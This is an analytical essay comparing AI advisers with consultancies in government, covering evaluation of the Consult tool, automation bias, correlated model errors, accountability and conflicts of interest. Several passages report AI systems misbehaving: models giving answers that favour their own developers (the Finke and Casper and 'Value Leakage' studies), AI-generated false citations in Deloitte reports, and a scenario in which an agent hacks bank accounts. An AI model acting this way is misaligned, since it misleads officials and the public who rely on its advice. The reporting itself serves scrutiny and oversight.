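This method would make Consult look good even if the reviewers were independent-minded. Suppose two reviewers start from Consult's choices and each changes a different fifth of them. Each reviewer then agrees with Consult on 80% of responses but with the other reviewer on only 60%. Consult scores higher agreement with the reviewers than they do with each other, yet if every change was a justified correction, Consult was wrong on 40% of responses. A fairer test would hide Consult's choices from the reviewers until they had made their own.

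The two scores for the benefits consultation also come from different stages. The evaluators first compared reviewers with each other. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes before the evaluators calculated Consult's 0.82. This difference could matter a lot, because on a separate set of replies from a campaign website, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first stage and 0.86 in the second. Clearer themes might explain the jump, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw. The published results can't separate these explanations.

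The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives another comparison. On the water consultation, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one, so a tool that copied the first group would have scored 100%.

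The F1 score is also weak evidence of whether the list of themes was complete. Scottish reviewers used the label "Other", for points missing from the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes, and the reviewers later felt that Consult's longer original list had covered most of the responses they had labelled this way. The problem was smaller in the benefits consultation, where reviewers found that 4.5% of responses fitted none of the themes.

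A missing theme can matter even if only one person raised it. If an engineer explains why a proposed flood barrier would fail, her response counts no more in the average than any other. The ranking test for the benefits consultation ignored themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so it could not detect the loss of a theme like hers either. The water team dealt with this risk by reading stakeholders' responses in detail as well as using Consult.

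That precaution will matter more as officials check less. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually", though officials will still review the themes. This is reasonable for counting common opinions, especially if someone keeps checking a random sample, but riskier for finding unusual objections. Outsiders can at least debate these risks, because the Incubator published its methods, error counts and code.

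### Advice without an answer key

A reviewer can read a short consultation response and decide within half a minute whether Consult sorted it correctly. Nobody can check a recommendation to merge two agencies that way. Experienced officials may disagree about it, and later events may not show who was right. An AI system could give a department the same recommendation a thousand times and be wrong each time.

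Officials can still test parts of the advice. They can redo the arithmetic and check whether the sources exist and support the claims, which would catch false citations like those in reports that Deloitte wrote for governments. They can also plant a mistake in the background papers and see whether the system flags it. If a paper forecasts 20,000 new benefit claims by March, they can compare that figure with the actual number in March.

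A model's advice can be tested on past decisions, whose results are known, but those results may have been in its training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of AI forecasting, used 568 questions. The models' training data seemed to include the answers to some of them, so the study repeated its analysis on 414 that appeared unaffected.

None of these checks shows whether the central judgment is right. A paper written by an AI or a consultant could cite real documents, add up correctly and make sensible forecasts, and still recommend the wrong merger because it gave too little weight to staff morale. AI's advantage for the auditor is therefore greatest in routine work and smallest in the strategic advice for which governments pay consultants the most.

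### What vendors disclose

A public body without the staff to run its own tests may have to rely on what the vendor tells it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, created a form called the AI FactSheet to help public bodies choose what to buy. It has 23 open questions on how a system works, what data trained it and how well it performs, and more than 300 American public bodies use it.

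In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public bodies. They scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much useful information it gave. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods".

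The answers on performance were just as thin. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, although 18 of those named or alluded to a measure. Where vendors did give results, none had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare products. If a vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing without describing the test, a buyer could not tell whether the test was hard or easy.

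The interviews help explain why. Coalition members can search the completed forms like a catalogue, and one small vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also worried about giving information to competitors. Some buyers did not ask for more, and one official cared only about whether the product solved the problem. The coalition mostly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

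These were voluntary public documents, and vendors may reveal more in private once a sale is likely. Kuehnert and colleagues found that some officials base their next question on a vague answer. This is sensible, but it requires the official to recognise that the answer is vague. A large department could avoid the problem by testing the product on its own cases before buying. A small town may have neither the cases nor anyone who can design the test, so it benefits much less from AI being testable.

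### When the reviewer defers

Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, before officials commonly used large language models. Participants made a decision about a teacher's job after receiving advice that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

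People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different bias, which they called selective adherence. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, and again they treated advice from the algorithm and the human expert alike. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

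These results show that people treated both kinds of adviser alike, not that officials check algorithms properly. An official who trusts an AI system too much may therefore have trusted consultants too much also. Later work suggests that trust in AI depends on familiarity with it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task based on identifying aircraft. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of its advice, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Many officials now probably belong to the group that knows a little.

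When Scottish officials reviewed Consult's work, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so they were not approving everything. They also spent longer on longer responses. Yet afterwards they thought they should have trusted the AI's first list of themes more, and they wanted to check fewer responses next time. They may have been right, since Consult did well. The danger is that a department short of reading time will keep the same level of trust after the tool or the task has changed.

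Readers are more likely to defer to advice that is well written. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Reading a briefing is different from being asked for money, and a persuasive argument can also be correct. But readers often take clear, confident prose as a sign that the writer understands the subject. Consultants have long benefited from this, and AI can now produce such prose about anything, including subjects on which it is wrong.

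### Whether a second opinion helps

A department that doubts one AI adviser can ask another, and agreement between them is reassuring if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 of the questions, which is 10 out of 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share becomes:

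**both wrong = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9**

The table compares independent advisers with two pairs that share errors. The correlation of 0.42 comes from a test of leading AI models. The last column is a hypothetical case in which each adviser shares 70% of the other's errors.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.42 | 70% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 848 | 870 |
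| They disagree | 180 | 104 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 48 | 70 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.3% | 7.4% |

If two advisers make mistakes independently, their agreement cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 1%. Agreement barely lowers that chance if they usually make the same mistakes, and comparing their advice then reveals only 30 of the first adviser's 100 mistakes. The department also sees fewer disagreements between such advisers, so they look more reliable even though they are less useful as a check on each other.

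The evidence suggests that AI models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. This figure can't be used directly in the table because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

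Later studies mostly agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a department could not have known which one.

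Human advisers' errors may be more varied than those of AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, including the now dated GPT-4o, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figures come from earlier research, so the gap is only a rough estimate. Consultants may also be more alike than ordinary forecasters, since big firms recruit similar graduates and teach them similar methods. Still, a second consultancy might check an AI system's advice better than a second AI system would, if the decision is worth the fee.

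Choosing a model from another company is an unreliable way to get an independent check. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested small open models and found that a checker from a different family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit itself with a more decisive one helped, though the study compared only six arrangements. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading models shared few errors with open-weight ones, with a correlation of 0.07. A department could measure this by giving both advisers questions with known answers and counting how often both get the same question wrong.

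Adding more advisers also helps less than one would expect from the figures for pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, much more often than the average correlation between pairs would predict. On those questions, a panel of these models would have produced no correct answer to compare with the wrong ones.

### One model advising many bodies

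A council that gets bad advice from a consultancy may discover the mistake by comparing its decision with that of a neighbouring council that hired a different firm. If 200 councils ask the same AI model how to interpret a new housing rule, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing their decisions would not reveal it.

Shared judgments can also lead every organisation to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used an AI model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the difference is justified, since good judges would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. But a small charity applying to 20 public bodies for a grant could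 be rejected by all of them because of the same misunderstanding.

A shared model also makes mistakes easier to correct. Once somebody finds the mistake, every council can learn of it at once, and one good set of test questions can serve them all. One update can correct the model for every council, whereas large consultancies also advise many bodies but can't correct all their consultants that way. To benefit from a shared model, governments would need somewhere to report AI mistakes and someone to warn the other users, because a council that corrects its own housing advice without telling anyone leaves the other 199 with the error.

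## Who answers when the advice is wrong

If a council evicts tenants because an AI system gave it wrong advice about a housing rule, correcting the system will protect future tenants but won't help those who lost their homes. The evicted tenants will want somebody to explain the mistake and put it right. Critics of consultancies complain that buying advice makes it hard to find that person, and many people expect AI to make it harder still.

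### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", a person or body that can judge what the actor did, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from having to answer in front of television cameras to a prison sentence. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. By this definition, publishing a register of AI systems is not accountability, though it may give a forum something to ask about.

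Consultancy strains every part of this relationship. Confidentiality limits what can be explained. The University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector* argues that firms and their clients prefer secrecy and justify it as "commercial confidentiality". An MP who doesn't know that a report exists can't ask a minister about it.

When a consultant's advice is wrong, it is difficult to establish who should answer for it because consultants only recommend. The minister can say she followed expert advice, and the firm can say the decision was hers. Both statements may be true, and each party can refer questions to the other.

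Holding anyone responsible for bad advice is difficult because so many people contribute to it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose a team of consultants and civil servants drafts a plan, three officials amend it and a committee approves it. If the plan fails two years later, when half of them have changed jobs, each of those who remain can point to a part that someone else wrote.

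Bovens describes four ways round the problem. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each person for their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it requires someone to work out who did what. The first two do not, and a forum can use them just as easily when the advice came from a machine. A minister can answer to parliament for a decision whether her department got the idea from McKinsey, ChatGPT or a junior official.

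### Chiang's argument

Ted Chiang thinks that avoiding this kind of questioning is part of what consultancies sell. In his 2023 New Yorker essay *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, he argued that bosses often want to do something unpopular without taking the blame. If they hire consultants, they can say they were following independent, expert advice. AI gives them the same excuse, because a company can say it is only doing what the algorithm recommends, even though the company chose the algorithm.

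Chiang thinks better-behaved AI would not solve this problem. In a passage quoted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023), he imagines software that obeys its users perfectly and repeatedly checks that it has understood them. It could still do as much harm as McKinsey, because the harm comes from what the clients want. He thinks an AI that offered only socially responsible advice would not help either, because most companies would choose a different one.

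Chiang was writing about companies, but his argument also applies to a minister who wants to close hospitals. It holds only if decision-makers use advisers as cover and the cover works. There is some evidence against AI being attractive as cover. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. Managers who want to share the blame may therefore still be better off with a consultancy.

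### Whether blame moves

The claim that the cover works is easier to test, because researchers can describe a failure to people, vary who was involved and ask whom they blame. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports such an experiment with 1,000 people in England. Everyone saw photographs of badly damaged roads in an imaginary town, and each of four groups got different information about who ran road maintenance. The table shows how much each group blamed local politicians, on a scale from 0 to 100.

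| What people learned about road maintenance | Average blame for politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed it | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the council managed it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 |

Contracting out did not significantly reduce blame compared with either of the first two groups. Delegating to the council's own unit significantly reduced it, by about 4 points, compared with politicians managing the work themselves. But James and colleagues mention in a note that the two reductions do not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which arrangement protects politicians better.

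A later replication makes that conclusion even less likely. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, some of them in Hong Kong and South Korea. They found that contracting out reduced blame, although delegation generally had weaker effects in East Asia. So contracting out probably protects politicians somewhat, but it may lower their blame score by only a few points from a starting level above 75. Both experiments concern a firm that runs a service, whereas a consultancy usually only advises.

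Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) directly tested how advice affects the blame a judge receives. In their American experiments, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Some people read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. If Chiang is right, people would blame a judge who followed the algorithm less than one who decided alone.

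In the first study, with about 2,800 people, the judge who followed the algorithm got slightly more blame, by 9% of the scale. People also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference. In a second study, with about 1,400 people, the increase was smaller and not significant. Some participants seem to have thought the judge had given up a duty to use his or her own judgment. That would explain why following advice didn't excuse the judge, although the statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result.

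Other experiments have found that AI does protect decision-makers. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2024), the 1,098 Chinese citizens surveyed blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports that people were less likely to find a company legally liable if it had discriminated by algorithm. In *The algorithm let them do it*, which covers courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, advice from AI reduced the responsibility that people assigned to a biased decision-maker about as much as advice from a human did.

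Blame may depend more on what the advice recommended than on who gave it. Leib and colleagues let people spend their own money to punish others for real selfish choices. Participants punished selfishness less if an adviser had encouraged it, and more if the adviser had recommended generosity. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no difference. Commissioning advice is therefore risky for a minister, since a report that recommends against her plan will make her look worse if she goes ahead.

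People can also blame the human more because a machine was involved. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a mistake in a bank's loan decisions, where it was unclear which member of a two-member team had caused it. People gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as that human. They saw the AI as less free to act otherwise.

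But the result can reverse when the AI clearly chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. The public may therefore blame officials less for each mistake if governments move from drafting assistants to agents.

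These experiments only partly support Chiang's argument. Having an adviser sometimes reduces blame, but AI is not clearly a better excuse than a person. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, but less responsible if an outside company had developed the algorithm than if the public body had built it. This last finding should worry governments most, because it gives officials who want to avoid blame a reason to buy AI even when their own engineers could build something better.

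Surveys may underestimate how well the excuse works in practice, because participants read a short, accurate account of who did what. After a real failure, journalists and committees can spend months establishing those facts, and the delay helps a manager who wants to avoid blame. Public blame is also only one part of accountability in Bovens's sense, and a minister may face it without ever having to answer questions.

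### Whom to summon

Nobody can summon an AI model before a committee, sue it, dismiss it or shame it, as they could a human adviser. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out that the threat of punishment works on officials because they care about their freedom, pay and rank. A court or manager has nothing comparable to take away from software.

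A parliamentary committee can't summon an AI system, but it can summon the vendor's executives and the officials who used the system, just as it summons the consultancy that wrote a report and the officials who relied on it. A court can also order the vendor to pay damages, and a government can stop buying from it. The user can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed.

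Ordinary people are less consistent than that tribunal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear fault because the law doesn't treat it as a person, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

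An employer usually takes on an employee's share of the blame, so one might expect the company to do the same for its product. The table shows how one participant changed their answer in a case about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

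Participants ended up assigning more fault to the victim and the user, and less to the company than at the start. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Many of these participants may have scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgments the victim or user gained more fault than that would explain. These are small numbers from invented cases, but the direction is worrying. In a government office the user is an official and the victim is often a member of the public, so a vendor could escape blame at their expense.

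Consultancies and AI companies also differ in whether anyone at the supplier has read the advice. A partner in a consultancy normally reads a report before it goes to the client, and a committee can ask her why it recommended closing one hospital and not another. Nobody at an AI company has read the answer that its model gave a particular official. Asking the model to explain that answer produces new text, which may have little to do with how it reached the answer. The vendor can answer for how it built and tested the product, but the official may be the only person who ever saw the advice.

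### What the contracts promise

Contracts reflect this difference. The table compares the British government's standard terms for recent consultancy agreements with the standard business terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. A warranty is a promise about quality, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually when a third party sues.

| | Consultancy, UK government terms | AI model, vendor's standard terms |
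|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The firm will use reasonable skill and care | No promise that answers are accurate |
| Limit on what the supplier pays | £5 million or 150% of the yearly charges, whichever is greater, unless the order states another figure | Roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Indemnity | Covers claims that the work infringes someone's intellectual property | Covers similar claims, with exceptions |

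On these terms, a department that buys £1 million of consultancy could recover up to £5 million, while one that pays £100,000 for an AI model could recover about £100,000. If the same limit applied to one of the American $1 deals, the agency could recover only $1. Governments can negotiate better terms than ordinary customers, and US agencies can't legally promise to cover a vendor's losses without limit, so they strike out clauses that would require it. But a department with little bargaining power may get only the standard terms.

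The consultancy's higher liability limit protects a department less than it appears to. To collect anything, the department has to show that the firm was careless and that the loss came from the advice, not from the department's own decision to follow it. It would also have to argue in public that its officials accepted bad work. Most disputes end before that point, with the client accepting a correction or a refund.

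### False citations in two Deloitte reports

In 2025, Deloitte had to correct two government reports that cited sources that did not exist. One was for Australia's employment department, which had paid the firm A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed that it cited works his colleagues had never written. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and returned the final instalment of its fee, about A$98,000 or 22% of the total. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

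The second report was a plan for staffing the health service in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that opposes governments' reliance on consultants, says it cost $1.6 million. The Independent, a local news outlet, found the false citations in November 2025. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct them and stood by its recommendations, but did not offer a refund in its first response.

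Outside readers found the faulty citations in both published reports after officials had accepted the work. If the governments had kept the reports confidential, the citations would probably still be there. These mistakes were unusually easy to prove, since anyone can look for a book in a library catalogue. Consultancies don't have to return their fees for mistakes that are harder to prove, such as recommending the wrong number of nurses.

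The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that Deloitte either didn't understand the technology or didn't bother to check its output. Either way, a named firm had put its reputation behind the text, and both governments knew whom to hold responsible. If the departments' own staff had produced the same pages with a chatbot, there would have been no fee to return, and the responsible official would have had to answer for the errors alone.

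### Robodebt

The court judgment that Deloitte's report misquoted concerned Robodebt, a scheme under which the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. When the two did not match, a computer spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

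Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000. The computer averaged this to A$500 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and so calculated that the government had overpaid her. She then had to prove this wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from over 400,000 people.

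The Robodebt calculation was simple division, and officials had chosen to use it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law, yet the proposal that went to cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary. Accountability failed because people in authority did not ask questions or did not pass on the answers. The computer did what its designers intended, so Robodebt is poor evidence that accountability fails when machines become too complicated to understand.

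In 2017, the department that ran the scheme hired PwC to review it for nearly A$1 million, which gave the consultancy a chance to raise the alarm. PwC drafted a report but never delivered a final version, and the department accepted a presentation instead. This kind of outcome helps anyone who wants to avoid questions, because a committee can't ask for a report that was never delivered. AI could make questions harder to avoid in this way, since a system that logs every request and reply leaves a record even when nobody writes a final report. That record helps only if the department keeps the logs and has to produce them.

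The government did not admit that the method was unlawful until 2019, and it later repaid the money. In 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. Several of the most senior had already left, so the inquiry could publish findings about them but not discipline them.

### The school at Minab

In the Iran war, which started on 28 February 2026, the US military used Palantir's Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Accountability for that strike has barely begun. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI.

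The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

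These positions can all be true, so they settle little. If the intelligence was out of date, Maven could have worked as designed and still marked a school as a target. Amodei may also really not know what happened, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. If so, one of the two companies a committee might summon can't explain it. Only the Pentagon has the full record, which it has not published.

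The fact that a human made the final decision doesn't settle much either. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages at least one every 86 seconds. That doesn't show that anyone approved the strike in 86 seconds, because many people may have shared the work and analysts could have prepared some targets months earlier. An investigation would need to establish how long the approver had, what they saw, and whether they could have discovered that the building was a school.

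### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame in cases like this. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions. But a machine that learns from experience may come to follow rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't predict. Neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is responsible.

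One objection is that people are often responsible for things they can't predict. A man who keeps a tiger doesn't know what it will do on a given day, but he chose to keep it. In the same way, an official who lets an unpredictable system decide benefit claims has made a predictable mistake. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) similarly argues that any gap in responsibility would come from the arrangements people choose and not from the technology. Schmitz and Bryson apply this to government. They argue that "ethics sinks", places where responsibility disappears, result from decisions about how to design the system and the office around it.

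The opposite worry is that too many people are responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues cite the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's term for this, "responsibility abundance". Minab looks more like abundance than a responsibility gap, since commanders, analysts and two companies may all have contributed. This is the problem of many hands again, with more parties involved.

Matthias's argument is strongest when everyone has behaved sensibly. If a vendor tested its model well, a department bought it for good reasons and an official checked its answers carefully, a rare mistake could still ruin someone's life, and it might be unfair to condemn anyone for it. The victim can still receive compensation, because product liability law often makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defect causes even if it took all reasonable care. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU applies such a rule to AI products released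 from 9 December 2026. A minister can also answer to parliament for a mistake she could not have prevented, since Bovens's definition requires someone to explain and face consequences but not to be morally guilty.

### Naming an official

Many governments therefore require a named person to answer for each AI system. Canada's rules on automated decisions give this duty to the senior official in charge of the programme. Caputo argues that outsiders can't review or punish government action unless they can identify who was responsible for it. An official who knows she will have to defend a system also has a reason to ask awkward questions before it goes live.

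But naming a responsible official is of limited use if she can't check the work. Suppose she must approve 200 AI-drafted decisions in a seven-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. She can check 21 of them and has to approve the other 179 unread. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, she will approve about nine unchecked mistakes every day. When one of them causes a scandal, it will be easy to identify her as responsible, but punishing her won't prevent the next scandal.

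The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people readily blamed the human who worked alongside an AI, so the public would probably accept the official as a scapegoat, which would suit both vendors and senior managers.

Schmitz and Bryson want clear human lines of accountability, and they say that people who work with AI must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters as much as skill, because an official who detects a bad answer can do little about it without the power to delay the decision.

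These conditions also suggest whom to name. The official in the example can fairly answer for the 21 decisions she had time to check. The person who set the target of 200 should answer for the rest, along with whoever decided the system was accurate enough to run with so little checking. Those people could have hired more staff, lowered the target or refused to buy the system. A rule that names only the last person to click "approve" leaves out everyone who had those choices.

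## Whose interests shape the advice

An official with the time and authority to check advice can still miss a slant in it. Every fact in a report may be right even though the adviser left out the cheapest option or gave the official the conclusion she was hoping for. A consultancy's advice can be slanted because the firm wants another contract, also works for clients with opposed interests, or tells the client what it wants to hear. An AI system's advice could be slanted for similar reasons, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

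### Selling the next contract

In 2015, the consultancy Bain began a six-week review of South Africa's tax authority for about 2.6 million rand. Extensions raised the total cost to 164 million rand, and in 2018 a judge-led inquiry found that the resulting reorganisation had badly damaged the authority. According to the University of Bristol, consultancies oversell because of how they pay and promote people. Sales count most in practice, though firms may assess staff on many criteria.

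Although an AI model earns no bonus, its vendor earns more when officials use it more under usage-based pricing, as in the newer American deals. Such a vendor could profit by having the model spread an answer over several exchanges or end each exchange by offering to do more work. There is little direct evidence that vendors do this to governments.

AI models sometimes advise people to remain customers of the company that made the model. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 received a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. When asked how the user should change their dealings with Anthropic, the model recommended keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable, and a fair-minded friend might have given the same advice. To show bias,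 they needed to compare thousands of answers.

### Models that favour their makers

A US congressional committee reported in 2022 that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked on related topics for both the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and makers of opioid painkillers. McKinsey denied that this was a conflict of interest.

AI vendors also sell to both regulators and the companies they regulate. A model can reveal one customer's secrets to another only if the vendor trains it on the first customer's conversations, which the big vendors' business terms usually rule out by default. A more serious conflict is that governments both regulate AI companies and buy from them, and officials may now ask those companies' models for advice on regulation and purchasing.

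Finke and Casper tested whether AI models are lenient towards the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

A model's favourable answer about its own company doesn't prove bias, because some companies have milder scandals and some models give favourable answers about every company. Finke and Casper adjusted for both. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is more favourable, other models score 0.40 on stories about company A and 0.50 on stories about its rivals, while A's own model scores 0.55 and 0.50. The other models score 0.10 lower on A than on its rivals, and A's model scores 0.05 higher, so its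 partiality is 0.15. The table gives their estimates.

| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect is clear for four companies and absent for three, so it isn't an inevitable result of building a model. It is also too small for an official to notice from one answer. Finke and Casper don't know the cause. A company might deliberately train its model to protect the company's reputation, or might do so by accident, for instance by using text that its own employees wrote. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. That may be progress, but newer models may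 also be better at recognising a test.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in practical advice. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. In another test, the user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and wanted research papers on how much interesting work matters.

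One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the user had a job offer from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Someone who checked the reference would have found a real paper, described more or less correctly. Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers about an offer from Anthropic, which the other models almost never did.

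OpenAI's models showed no such bias in either test, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. OpenAI's models did favor OpenAI in Finke and Casper's experiment, so a model that is neutral about investments may still favor its developer when discussing scandals.

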